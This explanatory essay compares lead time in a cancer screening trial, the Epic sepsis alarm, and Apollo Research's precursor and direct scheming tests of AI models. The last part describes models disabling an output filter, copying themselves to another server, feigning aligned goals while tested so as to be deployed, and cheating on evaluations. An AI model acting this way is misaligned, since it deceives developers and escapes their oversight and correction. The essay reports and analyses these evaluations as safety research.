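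The main outcome was the rate of stage III and IV diagnoses for 12 types of cancer that cause more than 60 per cent of cancer deaths. Stage III roughly means that the cancer has grown into neighbouring tissue, and stage IV that it has spread to distant parts of the body. The trial's designers thought the test would most likely reduce these diagnoses by about 20 per cent, but 706 people in the test group and 688 in the control group received one. The table gives the rate in the test group divided by the rate in the control group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

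| | Stages III and IV combined | Stage IV alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) | 0.86 (0.74–1.00) |
| First round | 1.19 (0.98–1.43) | 0.91 (0.71–1.18) |
| Second round | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) | 0.78 (0.57–1.06) |
| Third round | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 0.74 (0.57–0.95) |

Doctors diagnosed more early cancers in the test group, 647 at stages I and II against 559 in the control group. They diagnosed fewer at stage IV, 342 against 397, but an increase at stage III cancelled out that drop. The trial missed its main outcome, so its analysis plan did not allow a formal test of the stage IV result.

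Accounts of the trial differ. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives 142,942 participants, although the paper reports that only 142,826 people consented. NHS-Galleri's summary gives a fall in stage IV cancers of at least 20 per cent, which is true of the second and third rounds, but the fall over the whole trial was 14 per cent. The laboratory magazine CLP reported that the test had significantly reduced late-stage diagnoses, and mentioned further down that the trial had missed its main endpoint. The paper also has a second count of stage IV cancers, 341 against 394, which differs because it includes only one cancer and one stage per person.

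### Lead time inside the trial

Lead time can still distort a randomised trial that counts diagnoses, because a test brings diagnoses forward. Suppose the test finds a man's stage III cancer in the first year, and without the test his doctors would have found it in the sixth. The researchers counted after an average of about 3.3 years. By then he has added one late-stage case to the test group, while an identical man in the control group, still without symptoms, has added none. This makes the result look worse even if the test saves the first man's life. Sasieni and colleagues suggest unexpectedly long lead times as one reason for the extra stage III cancers in the first round. If they are right, the control group should catch up. They plan to repeat the analysis with another 12 months of data.

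Unlike a diagnosis, a death does not come sooner just because the cancer is found sooner. Some AI events resemble the diagnosis more than the death. If evaluators measure warning time from a precursor test to a direct test of the dangerous ability, they can shorten that time by running the direct test sooner or by trying harder to elicit the ability.

Lead time also makes the favourable results from the later rounds harder to interpret. Sasieni and colleagues argue that these rounds are closer to what a long-running programme would achieve, since the first round clears a backlog of undiagnosed cancers. That is reasonable, but clearing the backlog also makes the later rounds look better, because a cancer found in the first year cannot be a new diagnosis in the third. A health service that adopted the test would also have to go through the first round.

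Over the whole trial, 3,637 people in the test group were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 3,400 in the control group. The researchers cannot yet tell how many of the 237 extra diagnoses are early and how many are overdiagnosis. They think overdiagnosis is unlikely, citing earlier studies in which patients with a positive Galleri result survived about as long as other patients with cancer. If many of the tumours Galleri detected had been harmless, the patients with positive results would have survived longer on average.

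The usual accuracy figures do not show how many of the cancers a test finds are overdiagnosed. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that 937 of 1,801 positive results led to a cancer diagnosis, and that the test was positive for 31 per cent of the cancers diagnosed within a year of a blood sample. Both figures count an overdiagnosed cancer as a success.

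### Why stage is only a stand-in for deaths

GRAIL emphasises the fall in stage IV cancers, which treatment can seldom cure. Charles Swanton, one of the trial's chief investigators, calls the reduction clinically meaningful for that reason. In September 2026 a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration voted unanimously that the test is safe, 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2 with one abstention that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026).

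Critics give more weight to the missed endpoint. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the trial, ran an editorial that asked whether the test is ready for population-wide screening and answered with "an unambiguous 'no'" (quoted in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test*). Anthony Letai, director of the US National Cancer Institute, warned in The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026) that using "sub-ideal tests" on a large population can cause harm. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* says that nobody yet knows whether the test saves lives.

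Even a clear fall in late-stage diagnoses would not have settled that. Finding a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV helps a patient only if treatment then works better than it would have later. Feng and colleagues at the International Agency for Research on Cancer compared late-stage diagnoses with deaths across 41 randomised screening trials, according to The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*. Thirteen trials found significantly fewer late-stage cancers, but eight of those 13 found no effect on deaths. Of the trials in which screening reduced deaths, 44 per cent had found no reduction in late-stage cancer. The two outcomes agreed well for lung cancer and poorly for bowel and prostate cancer, which makes a combined count over 12 cancer types especially hard to interpret.

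GRAIL replies that these were trials of single-cancer tests, and that a trial measuring deaths takes a decade or two, by which time the test is obsolete. The delay is a real problem. As a partial remedy, Lori Minasian of the National Cancer Institute has proposed storing the raw blood measurements and applying newer software to them later. This would help because most of the improvement in these tests is in the software that interprets the measurements.

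Before the NHS-Galleri results came out, *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* simulated three yearly rounds of screening. In the simulation, late-stage diagnoses fell by 6 to 23 per cent over three years, but deaths fell by only 6 to 9 per cent over five years. The NHS-Galleri researchers will compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final visits, though they did not design the trial to be large enough to detect a difference reliably.

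## The Epic sepsis alarm: warnings that came after doctors had acted

Cancer researchers can only estimate when a patient would have noticed a tumour without the test. Hospital records give better evidence of when doctors recognise a danger, because every order for a blood test or an antibiotic has a time on it. Researchers have used these times to test the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version performed weakly when they counted its warnings up to the moment a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and no better than chance when they counted only the warnings it gave before doctors began to act.

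Sepsis plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic sells medical records software that covers 54 per cent of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its sepsis model uses those records to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert. Michigan's hospital chose 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommends.

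### Why researchers count to the formal criteria

No single test shows that sepsis has begun, so researchers work out the time of onset from patients' records. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis when doctors suspect an infection and a score of organ function worsens by at least two points. Researchers infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and for a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. A computer can apply these criteria to thousands of patients. Discarding the model's scores from after the onset also seems to guarantee that the model is predicting sepsis, not just detecting it once it has begun.

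Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later gave a pooled figure of 0.65.

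The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays and still missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It flagged 843 cases, but in 660 of those the patient received antibiotics on time anyway. In the other 183, or one for every 38 stays with an alert, the alert could have prompted earlier treatment.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over "the onset and timing of sepsis". He considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to a hospital, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

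### Scores from before the first order

Doctors start treating patients without waiting for the formal criteria, and a national quality measure rewards US hospitals for treating early. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for the first sign that doctors had begun to act: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe an illness is.

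The data covered 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766, or 4.9 per cent, involved sepsis. In 84.8 per cent of the sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point, and a quarter of the orders came more than 11 hours before it.

For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score before a cut-off and repeated the analysis with three cut-offs.

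| Scores counted up to | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Sepsis criteria met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| First sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row is of little use to a doctor because it includes scores from after sepsis began. In the last row, 5 per cent of flagged stays involved sepsis, about the same as among all stays, so alerts gave almost no information before doctors acted.

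The most likely explanation is that the model's warnings reflected the doctors' own suspicion. Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, told the University of Michigan that some of the data probably encodes that suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

However, the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates the effect of using orders, because an earlier cut-off also gives the model less data. The median number of orders in the record was 22 at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so perhaps 0.06 of Epic's fall comes from using the orders.

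The scoring method may explain why Epic's figure was worse than chance. It used each patient's highest score, which tends to be higher for patients with more scores. A patient without sepsis and without any of the four orders could accumulate scores until discharge, and the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. A patient with sepsis often had only a few hours of scores before the first order.

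Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the first version at two emergency departments in Houston. In the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after onset. The median lead time was 0 minutes, even when measured to the point when patients met the sepsis criteria. The alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart, so its timing depended partly on whether someone was already paying attention to the patient.

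### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system trains on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Then they moved the cut-off time from when patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if one came earlier.

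| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median hours from alarm to criteria | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Median hours from alarm to first order | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The AUROC barely fell, which is good evidence that a sepsis model can do more than detect doctors' suspicion. The lead times fell more. The hours from alarm to criteria are the reported lead time, and the hours from alarm to first order are roughly the net lead time. Oregon has the longest reported lead time, but it shrinks by two thirds when measured to the first order, and Michigan's net lead time is twice as long as Oregon's. For at least a quarter of the flagged patients in Oregon, the alarm and the first order came at almost the same time.

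Even the shorter times probably overstate how early the model warns. The medians cover only patients whom the model flagged before the cut-off. A patient whose alarm came after the first order apparently counts as a miss and is left out. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria in that hour without one, which removed 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the system. Those patients had the least time for a warning, so leaving them out lengthens the median warning time. Yearly cancer screening has a similar bias because it misses fast-growing tumours.

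The alerts were also live, so they could affect the data used to judge them. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture ten minutes later, the net lead time is recorded as ten minutes, even though she might have taken three hours without the alert. Live alerts can also make the model look more accurate, because the orders they prompt help patients meet the criteria for sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not change when the new version replaced the old one, which suggests that this second effect was small.

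### How the definition of onset moves the lead time

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of live alerts by hiding the scores from doctors. They ran the updated model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals in 2024 and compared its output with three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3; SEP-1, which the US government uses to grade hospitals; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which public health officials use for surveillance.

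| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset depends on | culture or antibiotics | signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Sepsis cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Median hours from arrival to onset | 4.1 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Median lead time in hours | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The model is the same under every definition, but the longest lead time, under SEP-1, is more than three times the shortest. A hospital could therefore report a more impressive figure by choosing SEP-1. Under each definition, the lead time is about four fifths of the time from arrival to onset. The definitions select different patients, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the difference seems to come from how late each definition puts the onset.

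Even researchers who use the same definition of sepsis can date its onset differently. Suppose a doctor orders a culture at 8:00, the model raises an alarm at 9:00 and the patient's organ function worsens at 11:00. Ostermayer and colleagues date Sepsis-3 onset from the change in organ function, so the alarm comes two hours before onset. Dutta and colleagues date it from the culture or antibiotics, so the alarm comes an hour after onset.

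That choice also affects what their check for suspicion can show. When they discarded scores from after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, accuracy did not fall under Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event. But the onset under Sepsis-3 already depends on a culture or antibiotics, so there were few scores to discard. Under SEP-1, where the onset does not depend on orders, accuracy fell slightly. When they applied a more demanding check and stopped at the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision also rose, which suggests the mix of patients had changed, so the model's use of doctors' suspicion may not explain the whole drop.

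The updated model's high AUROCs are also partly due to easy cases. Two thirds of the patients in this study went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Among those admitted to the hospital, the AUROC was 0.75. Kamran's patients were all inpatients, so the two versions of the model were not tested on equally hard cases.

Doctors might want to act well before any of these onsets. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alarm with a lead time of four hours would have come three hours after the antibiotics. Doctors on a busy ward cannot give each case the full attention that the surveyed clinicians could, so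 7 hours is probably an upper estimate of how early doctors recognise sepsis in practice.

A deeper problem with using Sepsis-3 as the event is that a patient whose doctors never order cultures and antibiotics never meets the criteria, however ill the patient becomes. An alarm would help these patients most, but Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not include them.

### Proxies for recognition

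*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general method for such evaluations. Researchers cannot observe when a doctor first becomes worried, so they choose a recorded action, called a *recognition proxy*, to represent that moment. They must choose it before the analysis and then repeat the analysis with plausible alternatives. A note that mentions suspected infection may be the earliest proxy, but doctors sometimes write notes late or not at all. Test orders have clear times, but some are routine and don't reflect suspicion. Treatment usually comes later, and a diagnostic code can lag by days.

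Kamran and colleagues had already tried several proxies for when doctors recognised sepsis. Epic's first version had an AUROC of 0.61 before the first order for fluids, 0.55 before the first order for any treatment, 0.53 before the first blood culture and 0.49 before the first diagnostic test. Lactate was the first order in 47 per cent of cases. If many of those tests were routine, the combined proxy dates recognition too early and the headline AUROC of 0.47 understates the model's performance. But none of the alternatives gives an AUROC above the 0.62 for scores before the sepsis criteria were met, so the model performs poorly whichever proxy is used.

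An alarm that comes before the proxy may still be a lucky guess about a patient who was well at the time. To test whether the alarm reflected a real change in the patient, Yang and colleagues would have expert reviewers judge when that change first became recognisable. The reviewers see a patient's record as it stood at a given hour and decide whether it already shows a departure from the expected course. They don't see later treatment, the outcome or the model's output, and the sample mixes patients who later became ill with patients who did not. To prevent hindsight bias, the organisers reveal the record step by step and lock each judgement before showing more.

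The result is an interval between the last "no" and the first "yes". Suppose reviewers see no change at 6:00 and a clear one at 10:00, and the first order comes at 14:00. An alarm at 5:00 is a prediction, because there was nothing yet to recognise. An alarm at 8:00 could be either prediction or recognition. An alarm at 12:00 supports the claim that the model recognised the change two hours before the doctors acted. Because one well-timed alarm is weak evidence, the model also has to match the reviewers' judgements across all patients, with an acceptable number of false alarms.

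The paper is a proposal and analyses no patient data. Reviewing records hour by hour is expensive, and a doctor's unrecorded worry can still affect which measurements those records contain.

### A perfect score with no warning

The paper's appendix includes a proof that an alarm can predict well and have a long reported lead time even if it always comes after people have recognized the problem. The proof starts from the identity that reported lead time equals net lead time plus the time people would have had anyway, and then gives an example.

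In a hypothetical hospital, half the patients will develop a disease. At hour 1, a doctor correctly identifies them and orders a test for only those patients. At hour 2, the model uses the orders as input and raises an alarm for every patient with a test order. The disease appears d hours after the alarm. The model's AUROC is 1 and its lead time is d hours, but however large d is, the alarm comes an hour after the doctor's order. If the hospital records the disease a day late, the reported lead time grows by a day, although the alarm comes no earlier.

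In this example, the order is already in the record when the model is run, so the usual check for data from the future does not flag it. Real records contain plenty of such information. Yang and colleagues cite work by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues on about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which models came close to published benchmarks using only administrative data and records of staff activity, without vital signs or laboratory results.

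A model that relies on doctors' suspicion is also only as accurate as those doctors. In another constructed example from the appendix, doctors in one group judge correctly 90 per cent of the time and doctors in a second group 60 per cent. A model that bases its predictions on their orders is right equally often in each group, so it is least accurate where doctors most need help.

The same mistake is possible with AI capability tests, though no published work seems to apply recognition proxies to them. Suppose staff notice that a model is unusually good at breaking into systems, so they commission a harder test. A positive result then only confirms their suspicion, even if it comes long before an attack. Evaluators who run the same tests on a fixed schedule, with the same effort each time, are less likely to make this mistake than those who test harder when something worries them. The time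 of the first written concern, or of the request for extra tests, could serve as a proxy for when staff recognized the danger.

### Whether the alarm speeds up treatment

An alert can still be useful after a doctor already suspects sepsis. A doctor may order a lactate test, get called away and forget to check the result until an alert appears an hour later. Net lead time is negative here, but the patient gets antibiotics sooner than without the alert. Measuring this benefit requires a comparison with patients whose doctors see no alerts.

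One emergency department made that comparison by randomising patients. Doctors saw Epic's alerts for 285 patients, and the hospital silenced them for another 313. Patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors saw the alerts, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The silenced group shows when doctors act without the alarm, so measuring the gain doesn't require a proxy or a definition of onset. But Burgin and colleagues, whom Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, so the benefit may depend on how a hospital uses the alerts.

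Evidence about deaths is weaker. Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model, and the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44 per cent lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues caution that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff watching for sepsis may diagnose more mild cases. This would lower the death rate, as overdiagnosis does in prostate screening.

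## Apollo Research's scheming tests: whether early-warning tests fire first

In the sepsis studies, the same alarm had a longer lead time when sepsis was defined as starting later. The event is even harder to date in AI testing, because it is often the first positive result on a more demanding test, and that result cannot come before someone has written the test. Published work from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, shows how much this matters. Its staff wrote one set of tests as an early warning, later wrote another for the danger itself, and then ran both on the same models.

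The danger was scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users.

### The precursor tests and the direct tests

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes both suites. Apollo built the precursor tests in May 2024 to measure two abilities that a schemer would seem to need, self-reasoning and applied theory of mind. In one self-reasoning task, the model must write an email containing a particular word, but a filter blocks that word from the model's output. The model has to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. Applied theory of mind means keeping track of what somebody else knows. A user asks the model to use a doctor's email to order supplies for a gender reveal party, but wants the baby's sex to be a surprise. The model has to place the order without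 mentioning the sex and delete two emails that would reveal it.

Apollo published the direct tests in December 2024. In each test, the model receives a goal and discovers while working that its developers or users want something else. Apollo records whether the model deceives or undermines them to reach its goal. In the self-exfiltration task, for example, a model can try to copy itself to another server.

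Every task in both suites has three difficulty levels, which differ in how much help the prompt gives.

| | Filter task (precursor) | Self-exfiltration task (direct) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Explains the filter and names the file that lists the blocked words | Tells the model to pursue its goal at all costs and to ask whether its developers share it, and suggests copying itself elsewhere |
| Medium | Suggests trying out the phrase first and says that something will block it | Keeps the question about the developers but drops the suggestion |
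| Hard | No hint | Tells the model only to pursue its goal at all costs |

The difficulty levels are not equivalent across the suites. At the hard level, the filter task gives the model no help, while the self-exfiltration prompt still pushes it strongly towards its goal.

### Why seven months is not the warning time

Apollo built the precursor tests in May and published the direct tests in December. Neither date tells us when a model first passed the precursor tests or first became able to scheme, so the seven months between them don't measure how far ahead of scheming the precursor tests came. If Apollo had published the direct tests in July, the interval would have been two months, and if it had waited until the following March, it would have been ten, even though the models would have been the same.

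A direct test written earlier would probably have been positive on earlier models. In December, Apollo found that Claude 3 Opus, o1 and three other models could scheme when strongly pushed towards a goal. Anthropic had released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 (Pistillo and Stix, 2024, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*), so a direct test written that spring could have detected scheming before the precursor tests existed. But the precursor tests might also have been positive on Claude 3 Opus if Apollo had written them sooner, so this does not prove that they were late. Only running both tests on the same models would remove the effect of when each was written.

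Apollo gave the same 14 tasks to two of OpenAI's models, which allows a rough comparison of this kind. The results are in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and *o1 system card*.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 14 May 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| Publication of Apollo's results | 8 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| Self-reasoning | weak | moderate |
| Applied theory of mind | weak | moderate |
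| Apollo's conclusion | unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming | has the basic abilities for simple scheming |

If only a moderate grade counts as a warning, the warning time is zero, because the first model to get that grade could already scheme. If a weak grade is enough, the warning time is 35 days when measured between the two publications, or about four months when measured between the two releases.

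The evidence that o1-preview could scheme came mostly from another group of tasks that combined self-reasoning with theory of mind. In some of these, the model pretended to share its developers' goals while it believed it was still being tested, so that they would deploy it. Apollo therefore had fairly direct evidence of scheming 84 days before it published the direct suite, and an analyst could date the event to September instead of December. Apollo also recommended monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of scheming in high-stakes work such as automated AI research.

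### The back-test on 22 models

In July 2025 Apollo published a proper back-test. It gave 22 models simple tools, ran every test in both suites 100 times per model and recorded how often each model succeeded.

The researchers first checked whether models scored higher on easier versions of the tests, as they should. In the precursor suite, models did better on easy versions than on medium ones in 75.9 per cent of cases and worse in 8.3 per cent. In the direct suite, the figures were 55.3 and 7.9 per cent. Ties were much more common between medium and hard versions, because many models scored zero on both.

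They also compared the scores with a general index of model ability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the direct tests, and only the first was statistically significant. If the 22 models are treated as independent observations, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.412 runs from roughly zero to 0.7.

Apollo then examined whether the precursor tests would have worked as a trigger. For each difficulty level, it paired ten possible thresholds on the precursor tests with ten on the direct scheming tests. A model counted as a miss if it stayed below the precursor threshold but exceeded the scheming threshold, and as a false alarm if it exceeded the precursor threshold but not the scheming one. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because almost no model could have counted as one. Misses were common when the precursor threshold was at or above the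 scheming threshold. Apollo judged the error rates "unacceptably bad for high-risk cases".

If the precursor abilities come first, models should also score higher on the precursor tests than on the direct ones. They mostly did at the easy and medium levels, but not at the hard level. Apollo treated this as a check on which test fires first, but it is a weak check because it compares scores, not dates. An extra hint in the precursor prompts would raise those scores and make the precursor tests seem to fire earlier, much as a looser threshold would. To measure warning time, an evaluator would have to order the models by release date and find the first one to cross each threshold.

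Finally, Apollo fitted a straight line to predict direct scores from precursor scores. Precursor scores explained little of the variation (low R-squared), though easy precursor tests predicted easy direct tests better than medium tests predicted medium ones or hard tests predicted hard ones. Apollo noted that even this result overstated how well the precursor tests could have forecast the direct scores, because nobody in 2024 could have known which part of the direct suite would be most predictable.

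If the precursor and direct suites had nothing in common except general ability, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with general ability, 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34. Precursor scores would then explain about 11 per cent of the variation in direct scores. A precursor test has to predict direct scores better than that before it adds anything to an ordinary measure of how capable a model is.

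Apollo concluded that the easy versions of the precursor tasks were somewhat useful as predictors and that the hard ones were neutral or misleading. The hard versions usually depend on one unexpected insight. In the filter task, a model has to suspect that something is changing its output. Such changes almost never happen in normal use, so even very capable models often don't check for them and score zero. An evaluator who sees those zeros may conclude that scheming is a long way off.

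The grades in OpenAI's system cards used the same levels. A model had to pass at least half the hard tasks to be rated "strong", and one that passed only at the easy level was rated "weak". GPT-4o's weak grades were part of the reason it was thought unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. That conclusion may well have been right, but failing the hard tasks was less reassuring than the grading scale implied.

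### A threshold pair that looks reliable

A pair of thresholds can have no misses and still be nearly useless. The table compares a high scheming threshold with a low one in a hypothetical case where 12 of 22 models exceed the precursor threshold.

| | Scheming threshold 0.8 | Scheming threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the scheming threshold | 1 | 11 |
| Of these, models with a precursor alarm | 1 | 7 |
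| Misses | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms | 11 | 5 |
| Average number caught by 12 random alarms | 0.5 | 6 |

With the high threshold, only one model schemed. An evaluator could truthfully report that no model schemed without first setting off the alarm, but 12 alarms assigned at random would have caught that one model more than half the time. With the low threshold, 11 models schemed, which gave the alarm more chances to fail. It caught seven of them, only one more than random alarms would catch on average. Apollo's example of an almost trivial pair had a precursor threshold of 0.32 and a scheming threshold of 0.85.

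The number of models above the scheming threshold matters more than the number tested. If a precursor test misses a share q of all models that can scheme, the chance of seeing no misses among n such models is:

(1 − q)^n

An evaluator needs 29 models that scheme, with no misses, to rule out a miss rate of 10 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Apollo had 22 models in total. Related models from the same company also tend to behave alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

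Correlations from small groups of models are just as unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless tended to do worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

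### Ability and inclination

Apollo presented the back-test as a small piece of evidence, less rigorous than a published paper, and said both test suites could be much better. Its most important caveat is that the direct tests partly measure whether a model is inclined to scheme, not only whether it can.

Suppose two models would each succeed at scheming in 90 per cent of runs if they always tried, but one tries in 80 per cent of runs and the other in 20 per cent. They would score 0.72 and 0.18 on the direct test, and even a perfect measure of ability could not predict that difference. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* makes this point about real scores, warning that a model scoring 0.7 may be no more capable of scheming than one scoring 0.3. It also compares an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released one. The released version schemed about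 half as often when the prompt did not push the models towards a goal, but there was no significant difference when the prompt pushed hard.

Because scores depend partly on a model's inclination, a newer model can also score lower than an older one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came out after o1 but scored below it on the direct tests, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. If evaluators test a reluctant model first, they will date the event too late and overestimate the warning time.

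Reluctance can explain the weak linear prediction and many of the false alarms, but it explains the misses less well. A model that can scheme but prefers not to will score high on the precursor test and low on the direct test, which makes it a false alarm. A miss is a model that schemes despite scoring poorly on abilities it was supposed to need. Either those abilities are not necessary for scheming, or the tasks measured them badly, as Apollo's account of the hard tasks suggests. Reluctance may also have lowered the precursor scores, since a cautious model might refuse to disable a filter or delete a user's emails even if it knew how.

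Apollo's advice was to measure the dangerous ability directly wherever possible, and to try to build a direct test before settling for a precursor.

### When the dangerous ability does not exist yet

Seven months earlier, two Apollo staff members, Pistillo and Stix, had argued for relying much more on precursors. They proposed that developers break each dangerous ability down into "but for" skills, simpler skills that the ability requires, and tell government institutes as soon as a model acquires one. They compared this to a burglar, who cannot rob a vault without picking locks and cannot pick locks without good hand-eye coordination. Their example scale for scheming runs from a model that can reason about itself to one that can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing.

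A direct test cannot replace such a scale while the dangerous ability is still absent. Every model scores zero, and a zero one year before the ability appears looks the same as a zero ten years before. A precursor score that rises from one model to the next at least suggests that something is changing. The Apollo result is therefore a reason to distrust unproven precursors, but not to stop looking for them. Once some models have the dangerous ability, a "but for" claim is easy to check, since no model should have the ability without the skill if the claim is true. The misses in Apollo's grid are evidence against the claim, at least as Apollo's tasks measured those skills.

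Testing directly for scheming, but with hints in the prompt, may be a reasonable compromise. A model that schemes only when the prompt suggests how is probably closer to scheming unaided than one that fails even with the suggestion. Evaluators can therefore get an early signal without first working out which skills scheming requires. They would still need to back-test whether models scheme with hints before they scheme without them, and how much earlier.

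For some dangers, researchers cannot ethically run a direct test even when the ability exists. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends safe substitute tasks for those cases, but only after researchers have shown that they predict performance on similar tasks. Its example of a minimum standard is an R-squared above 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction. In Apollo's case, general ability alone would give an R-squared of 0.11, less than half that minimum.

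### Back-tests since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Apollo's comparison on newer models, but related work shows what a stronger back-test could look like. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) back-tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores on 38 models, using inputs such as computing power, release date and general ability instead of precursor tasks. This approach suits abilities that improve along with general ability. It would probably work less well for scheming, where the correlation with general ability was only 0.412.

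De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied a much smaller failure, in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself. They trained monitors to read a model's internal activity and raise an alarm before the repetition began. By the usual accuracy measure, monitors that warned early looked no better than monitors that warned late. A rule based only on response length scored almost perfectly on that measure, although it could fire only after the model had used its whole text allowance. When the researchers timed each alarm against the start of the repetition, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens (short pieces of text) before the start in two models and after it in the third.

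They also chose each alarm threshold using one set of responses and tested it on another. Apollo tried all its thresholds on the same 22 models, so some of the better pairs may have done well by luck. In a future back-test, researchers could choose the thresholds using older models and apply them unchanged to newer ones.

In very small models, a precursor can reliably appear before the capability it predicts. For *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 such models with identical settings but different random starting points. He wanted to predict induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Induction depends on a component that looks back at the previous token, and Howe used the formation of that component as the warning sign. The component formed before induction emerged in all 30 models, typically by about 15 per cent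 of training. Howe applied the same criterion for induction throughout training, so the recorded time of its emergence did not depend on when he devised the test.

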